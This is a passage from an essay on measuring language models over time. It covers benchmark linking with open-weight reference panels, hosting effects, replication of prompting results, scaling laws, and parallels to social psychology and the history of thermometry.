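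This would double the work. METR needs about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks to measure one model, although part of that time goes into learning how a new model behaves. With a panel of three models, each change to a suite like METR's would add several weeks of work. A benchmark of 500 short questions would take far less time.

Published scores usually come from less careful comparisons. Many of the results that Ho and colleagues combined came from outside sources, which generally do not use the same scaffold for different models. Some of these differences may average out across their large dataset. A panel of three is too small for that, so its operators have to control the conditions themselves.

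### Different machines

Differences in chips, number format and serving software can also make a link between scores unreliable. The easiest way to run a large open-weight model is to pay a hosting service, but the hosted model can then change without notice, which is the problem the panel was meant to solve. Most of the unexplained changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected were in hosted open-weight models.

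Even a single measurement requires care in choosing a hosting service. To test an open model, METR looks for a provider that offers "stable, correct inference" and keeps no data, because most of METR's tasks are secret. Developers of private benchmarks face the same restriction, and *How far behind are open models* warns that poor hosting may lower the scores of open models on such tests. Part of the apparent gap between open and closed models would then come from the hosting.

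A panel should therefore run on machines that its operators control, with a fixed number format and software that removes batch noise, such as Thinking Machines Lab's. But over ten years the operators will have to replace the chips, and the archived software may not run on the new ones.

Those who run the reference models can treat each replacement of hardware as a small change of scale. Before they switch off the old machines, they run the same prompts on both and compare the answers with one of the statistical tests for changed models. If the difference is no larger than the noise floor, they carry on. If it is larger, they rerun a few old benchmarks on the new machines and measure the effect on the scores. Small random differences matter little because they average out over hundreds of questions, but a systematic loss of accuracy would make it look as if the tests had become harder.

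Small models are much easier to use as references. A researcher can run the smaller Pythia models on one ordinary graphics card, while the largest open-weight models need a server with several expensive chips. But small models are also the first to score near zero on a hard test.

### Whether open models can represent closed ones

Linking assumes that if one test is harder than another for the panel, it is harder by the same amount for every other model. This assumption is the weakest point of the proposal, because models have different strengths. When Ho and colleagues compared their predictions with actual scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence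 that companies optimise their models for different purposes.

Suppose test 2 contains more programming than test 1, and model A was unusually good at programming. The panel's scores fall by 0.43 units, but A's score would have fallen by only 0.20. A would have scored 57% on test 2 instead of the estimated 51%, and B's lead would be 14 points instead of 20. Adding more open-weight models with the same weakness in programming would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

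Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, similarly criticizes measuring the gap between open and closed models with a single number, because it hides which capabilities the models have. An average lag of four months could mean that open models are four months behind in everything, or that they have no lag in mathematics and are a year behind in long programming tasks. In the second case, a panel of open-weight models would link two mathematics tests well but would link a mathematics test to a programming test poorly.

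A few tasks can greatly change a strong model's position. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, most models' time horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped by 40%, from about 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks that involve optimisation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply very good at this kind of work.

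The single scale predicts scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues' predictions explain an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Two tests of similar skills should therefore link reasonably well. The method is least reliable when the new test measures something the old one did not.

Researchers can check the assumption while a closed model is still available. Most closed models in the earlier table of lifespans lasted more than a year, which is often long enough for an important new test to appear. If researchers run A on test 2 beside the panel and A's log-odds fall by about 0.4, the panel represents A well. If they fall by 0.2, it doesn't, but researchers now have the score they were trying to estimate. After several such comparisons, they would know how far the panel's estimates for closed models are usually off and could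 widen their error margins to match.

A panel can also estimate only A's total score on test 2, not which questions A would have got wrong. It cannot show how A would have behaved in ways that nobody measured at the time. If test 1 was about programming and test 2 is about flattery, A's 62% and the reference models' scores on both tests are almost no help in estimating how much A flattered its users.

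## Whether knowledge can accumulate when every model is replaced

Reference models can supply an estimate of a missing score, but besides comparable scores, people want a science to produce findings that stay true after the models studied are gone. The sceptic's fifth premise, that results about an old model do not carry over to its successor, rules out such findings. Whether the premise is right depends on what a result is about.

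### Four kinds of claim

Some results concern a single snapshot, such as Chen, Zaharia and Zou's finding that the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 directly answered 8 of 100 sensitive questions. Turnover has made this figure less relevant, a silent update would make it unclear which system the figure describes, and retirement prevents outsiders from checking it.

Other claims cover a class of models, such as "language models reason better if the prompt tells them to think step by step". This class includes models that nobody has built yet, so every new generation can prove the claim wrong. Silent updates and retirement do less harm to such claims because researchers can test other members of the class, just as a biologist can recheck a result about mice without the original mouse. But if the effect appeared only in models that have since been retired, nobody can tell whether it was real.

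A third kind of claim describes a trend across generations, such as the claim that benchmark scores rise predictably with the amount of computation used in training. Such a claim needs turnover because it has to be tested on later models, which wouldn't exist if companies had stopped at GPT-4. A silent update can make one data point in the trend less certain. After a model is retired, its existing scores can still be used, but nobody can run it on new tests.

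Finally, some claims are about methods of measurement. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a test of recognising primes must also include composite numbers. This doesn't depend on GPT-4, so it will still hold even if new models make a particular test too easy to be useful.

Researchers often present findings about particular models as findings about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and that the odds of this rise by about 23% a year. Their hypothetical example is a study that tests GPT-4o mini without tools and reports that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis".

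The models in these papers are usually well behind the best. The median gap is 10.45 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point figure depends heavily on estimated test dates, because fewer than one in five of the full papers report when the tests took place. For the 746 papers that report a date and test a model with a known index score, the median gap is only 3.52 points.

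Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth," and some of these papers may be right about the newest models too. But when a conclusion about "AI" fails on the next model, the study may have provided evidence about only one model in the first place, so the failure doesn't show that knowledge has expired.

### The case against closed models

One response to the sceptic is to accept that the argument holds for closed models and study something else. Anna Rogers and colleagues took this position in 2023. Willison, in a post named after theirs, *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, quotes their view that for research purposes closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". They also objected to using closed models as *baselines*, the existing systems that a new method has to beat. BERT was once the baseline for the whole field. Rogers proposed that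 nobody should have to compare their work with a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible.

The rule about baselines is fairly modest, since it only limits what reviewers can demand. A student with a new method shouldn't have a paper rejected for not beating a product whose workings are secret and which may be gone before the paper comes out. Michaelov and colleagues report that ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major computational linguistics conferences, similarly advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines.

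The claim that nobody can meaningfully study closed models goes much further. Michaelov and colleagues defend a weaker version, in which the answer depends on what the researcher is trying to learn:

| Goal | Is a closed model good enough? |
|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can verify, such as a proof | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle |
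| Compare models | Only in principle |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle |
| Study a model's internal workings | No |

"In principle" means that somebody would first have to solve up to three problems. One is that versions change and disappear. Another is that a score measures the whole service, not just the model, so a hidden calculator could make the model look better at arithmetic than it is.

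The remaining problem is that closed models return too little information. Suppose a sentence describes a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater instead. A researcher might want to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the ending. No closed model that Michaelov and colleagues know of provides the probabilities of words the researcher chooses. The researcher could ask the model which ending makes more sense, but that also tests how well it answers questions, which favors larger and more heavily trained models.

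Michaelov and colleagues say that providers could reduce the version problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping it available for a reasonable time and assuring users that it stays the same. They know of no provider that does all this. If one did, they would accept measuring and comparing closed models, but only as complete products. Researchers still couldn't say why one product did better than another.

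The main objection to the strict position is that the most capable and most widely used systems are closed, so a study that excludes them answers a different question. A psychologist who wants to know how ChatGPT affects its users has to study ChatGPT. A government that wants to know what the best available system can do will not find out by testing an open-weight model that is several months behind.

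Michaelov and colleagues largely agree about the psychologist. They recommend that research on AI's effects on people should generally use the systems people actually use, and they make the same allowance for research on harmful outputs. They are stricter about capability. They think nobody should accept a claim about a closed model's performance without evidence that the researchers dealt with the threats to its reliability, and they don't consider a high reported score by itself a good reason to choose a closed model.

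This is good advice for choosing a model to answer a general question, such as how language models learn grammar, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to assess a particular product. Open and closed models already support partly different research. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, compared more than 250 publications that needed access to a model's weights with more than 130 that used closed models.

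So under the strict position, knowledge about open-weight models can still accumulate, but this does not answer the sceptic, whose argument was about the most capable models.

### An older dispute in social psychology

Psychologists had a similar argument half a century ago. Gergen (1973), in *Social Psychology as History*, claimed that theories of social behaviour mainly reflect the period in which they are written, because they rest on dispositions people acquire from a changing culture and because people behave differently once they learn about the theories. Someone who has read that bystanders rarely help in an emergency may decide to help.

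Both reasons apply to language models, and the second may apply more strongly to them than to people. Developers read the research, and they can train away a published weakness or train their next model to behave as if every user had typed a useful published prompt. A psychological finding spreads slowly and unevenly through a population, whereas a developer can change every copy of a model at once.

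In 1974, Barry Schlenker defended social psychology by arguing that scientific laws are conditional. A law that certain circumstances lead to a certain behaviour can remain true after those circumstances have become rare. *Comment on Gergen's "Social Psychology as History"* similarly suggests that fairly stable processes may produce very different behaviour because they operate in an endless variety of social conditions. On this view, psychologists should look for the processes and expect the behaviour to change.

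Gergen (1976) replied in *Social Psychology, Science And History* that a theory becomes untestable if its defenders keep adding conditions, because whenever a prediction fails, they can say that some further condition was missing.

That is a danger in AI research too, but researchers with open-weight models are better placed than psychologists to avoid it. They can change one condition at a time, such as the prompt or the amount of further training, and rerun the experiment on the same model. Psychologists can't raise the students of 1955 again with one thing changed. A conditional claim about models stays testable as long as researchers state the conditions beforehand and can still run at least one model that meets them.

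Researchers often don't report the model settings they used. Gringras and Salahshoor found that in papers on models with a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off, researchers reported which setting they used in only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts.

In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger discusses an even closer parallel, the experiments run on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. In one, researchers replaced the usual algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order. By the time the results appeared in 2023, Instagram's feed had become much more heavily algorithmic, so the experiment had compared the chronological feed with one that no longer existed. Researchers can't restore the old Instagram, just as they can't restore a retired model.

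Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, uses the term *temporal validity* for whether a finding will hold in the future. He argues that when the objects of study change quickly, researchers can't combine old findings into predictions without making assumptions about how those objects change. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* responds to a later version of this argument. It accepts that analysts generally can't produce findings that apply to the future without strong assumptions, but suggests that Munger's conclusions may be too pessimistic about research in practice.

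The disagreement is therefore partly about how much researchers may assume. If they can find a rule for how models change, they don't need models to stay the same, and they can test the rule on each new generation. Munger's *Knowledge Decays* also recommends more descriptive work, because researchers can keep a measurement up to date much more cheaply than an account of causes. For AI, that would mean rerunning simple tests on every new model and saving expensive experiments for effects that have a good chance of lasting.

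### Regularities across generations

Researchers have found some rules of this kind. A *scaling law* relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Developers usually estimate one by training a series of similar models, which most academics can't afford. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead estimated scaling laws from 77 existing models in 21 families. All were *base models*, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

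They collected the models' scores on standard benchmarks and looked for a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The most important combination, roughly a measure of general ability, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. Three combinations together account for about 97%. If S is a model's position on these three scales and C is the computation used to train it, the method assumes

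S ≈ θ × log C + ν

log-odds of success on a new task ≈ β · S + α

θ and ν vary by model family, because some developers get more ability out of the same computation. β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family. So researchers can estimate β and α from weak models, then use a stronger model's benchmark scores to predict how it will do on the task, even if its developer keeps C secret.

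Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the formula to the 47 models that used no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 and predicting the results of the other 30. (They used a lower limit for arithmetic, because too many models under the usual limit were already nearly perfect.) The tasks included multiplication and unscrambling words, where earlier researchers had thought ability appears suddenly and unpredictably in large models. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those from computation alone.

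They also published their predictions in May 2024, before some of the models used to check them existed. By 1 September they had 20 new models to check, including the largest Llama 3.1, and they report that the predictions held up well. This is direct evidence that results can carry over to new models, although four months is a short time and many of the new models came from families already in the data. A similar test on agent tasks, in which models act over many steps, was much smaller, with only GPT-4 and Claude 2 held out on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on another.

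Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger test in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They analysed about 5,000 existing results and evaluated another 2,400 open-weight models. Most of these models had received further training. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers drew a curve that 98% of models should fall below, given the computation used to train them. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, across four periods up to March 2025.

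On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. This is weak evidence that the curve is accurate, because the share can't exceed 100% and even a curve that was far too high would miss by only two points. Comparing the curve with a flat line that ignores computation is more informative. Across all six benchmarks, the curve's average error was 2.2 points, somewhat lower than the flat line's 3.6.

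The old curves also stayed above the best results of the newly tested models, some of which came out as late as March 2026. The main exception was difficult mathematics, where the relationship changed. According to a separate estimate, the top mathematics score for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% between the beginning and the end of the data, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. Predictions from the early mathematics curve would have been far too low for later models.

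Some of the progress in mathematics could come from memorised questions. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by predicting scores on a 2025 mathematics competition from scores on an older test. Models released after the competition did slightly better than predicted, but with 90 models the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15).

In their data, three combinations of scores again explained almost all the variation, about 95% this time. But only the most important one clearly rose with computation, whereas Ruan and colleagues had found that all three generally did within each family. The difference may come from the later training or from pooling the families. In either case, research accumulated as it should, because a second group tested an old result on mostly different models and found that one part held and another needed revision.

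Both studies relied mainly on open-weight models, so others can repeat most of the measurements. Zhang and colleagues found a similar curve for closed models on a set of hard science questions, but they could include only models whose training computation was known.

### Prompts that stopped helping

Other findings have lasted less well. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved language models' accuracy by an average of 35.93% across 17 models and 12 benchmarks. Asking a model to write out its reasoning, known as *chain-of-thought prompting*, became standard advice.

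For *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tested the same instruction in June 2024 on six newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They hand-picked 150 questions from each of five benchmarks to avoid the errors common in such collections. The average improvement was 0%, and the largest for any benchmark was 2.78%, which could be chance. The instruction lowered one model's accuracy on one benchmark by 11.33%.

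One possible explanation is that newer models reason step by step without being asked. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the instruction and 931 with it, but its accuracy hardly changed. If this explanation is correct, Gergen's second reason applies almost exactly: the finding became well known, developers trained its effect into their models because it worked, and the instruction then stopped helping.

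That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 often answered without writing out steps and still didn't benefit from the instruction. Vaugrante and colleagues also used different questions from the original study, so the effect may always have been limited to certain kinds of problem. Because both the models and the questions changed, we can't tell which mattered. To find out, somebody would have to run the new questions on the old models.

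The same paper contains a case where retirement clearly limits what anyone can learn. Another technique, Re-Reading, repeats the question before the model answers. Its inventors reported average gains of 2.7% on OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and 2.5% on Llama 2. Vaugrante and colleagues found a significant gain only on the two Llama 3 models. Anyone can still download Llama 2 and repeat that part of the original experiment. But OpenAI has retired GPT-3, so if the original GPT-3 result was wrong, nobody outside the company can show it.

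Interest in repetition has since returned. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) repeated the whole prompt with the models' reasoning turned off. It reported improvements in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and losses in none. On one custom task, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. The title limits the claim to non-reasoning LLMs, so a finding that repetition does nothing for a model with reasoning turned on would not refute it.

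The claim that chain-of-thought prompting helps may also survive if it is limited to certain conditions. Ruan and colleagues found that the technique helped base models on school mathematics problems, and that the benefit grew as the models became stronger. Their models had no training beyond pretraining and saw eight worked examples, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues gave chatbots a one-line instruction, so both results can be right. Researchers can still test Ruan and colleagues' result because many of the base models have public weights.

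Longer reasoning seems to help only some models. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) tested more verbose reasoning on four open-weight models and eight benchmarks. On a puzzle about letters, accuracy rose by 27.6 points for OLMo but by only 3.0 to 4.7 for the Qwen models. On school mathematics, one way of validating the results gave gains of 2.1 to 6.9 points for all four models, while another gave changes ranging from a loss of 1.9 to a gain of 2.7. When effects are this small, the choice of measurement method can determine whether a study finds one.

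### How thermometers improved

Other sciences have also had to improve their instruments without a trustworthy one to start from. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how this happened with thermometers. Early researchers could rely on a mercury thermometer only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, but checking this required a thermometer they could already rely on.

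People first judged temperature by touch. Early thermometers mostly matched touch about what was hotter or colder, so people came to trust them and then used them to correct touch. Next they needed fixed points for a numerical scale. Boiling water was an obvious choice, but its temperature varied with the air pressure and even with the vessel. The steam above it was steadier.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He put several thermometers of the same type in the same bath, since thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. Chang calls the whole process *epistemic iteration*. Each standard was good enough to help researchers build a better one,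 which they could then use to correct the earlier standard.

Nobody can check a benchmark against an independent measure of a model's ability, but AI researchers can apply Regnault's test. They can score the same answers in two ways, or give one model two versions of a benchmark, and see whether the results agree. The school mathematics results in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* do badly on this test. Regnault's test needs only one model that stays unchanged during the experiment, and the model can be old or mediocre.

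AI measurement differs from thermometry in its fixed points. Later researchers didn't need the ice that Anders Celsius had used, because other pure ice melts at the same temperature. A retired closed model has no such substitute. Researchers could also put an old thermometer and a new one in the same bath, even a century later, but they can compare two closed models only during the months when both are available. Archived open-weight models come closest to ice water, since every copy has the same weights, but a copy can replace only the same model, not a different one.

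Measuring heat also had two advantages that measuring AI ability may lack. Temperature turned out to be a single quantity, so successive instruments could measure the same thing. The dominance of one combination of scores suggests that ability may also be a single quantity, but a new kind of model could break the pattern. The second advantage is that publishing a measurement of water's boiling point doesn't change how water boils, whereas developers can train their next model to do well on a published benchmark.

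### Where the sceptical argument still holds

The argument that knowledge cannot accumulate when every model is replaced depends on two premises. The first is that knowledge can grow only if researchers can go back to the old model, and the second is that results about one model do not carry over to the next. Both premises are true of some claims and false of others.

| What the claim is about | Premise that fails | What the sceptic is still right about |
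|---|---|---|
| One snapshot of a closed model | Neither | After retirement, outsiders can't repeat or improve the test |
| A class of models | The need for the old model, if others in the class still run | Effects seen only in retired models, and sweeping claims about "AI" |
| A trend across generations | That results don't carry over, for as long as new models follow the trend | Mistakes in old scores, and abilities nobody measured at the time |
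| A method of measurement | The need for the old model, since another stable model will usually do | Methods that only the most capable closed models can test |

Trends depend on snapshots more than the table suggests, because each point on a trend is a measurement of particular models. Random errors in the old points tend to average out, but errors shared across models don't. Suppose ability appears to rise by 0.55 units a year over three years, or 1.65 units in total. If a faulty scoring rule made all the models from the first year look 0.2 units better than they were, the true rise was 1.85 units, or about 0.62 a year. Researchers could correct this by rescoring the old answers if they had saved them, but if the fault was in the questions, they would need to test the old models again.

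The argument is sound for a snapshot of a closed model, and some of the results people most need are about such snapshots. For example, whether a particular product gives dangerous advice to a teenager in distress depends on how that product behaves on certain dates. Neither a trend across other models nor a good result for its successor can settle the question. If the original test turns out to have missed the dangerous cases and the company has retired the model, outsiders can't run a better test on it.
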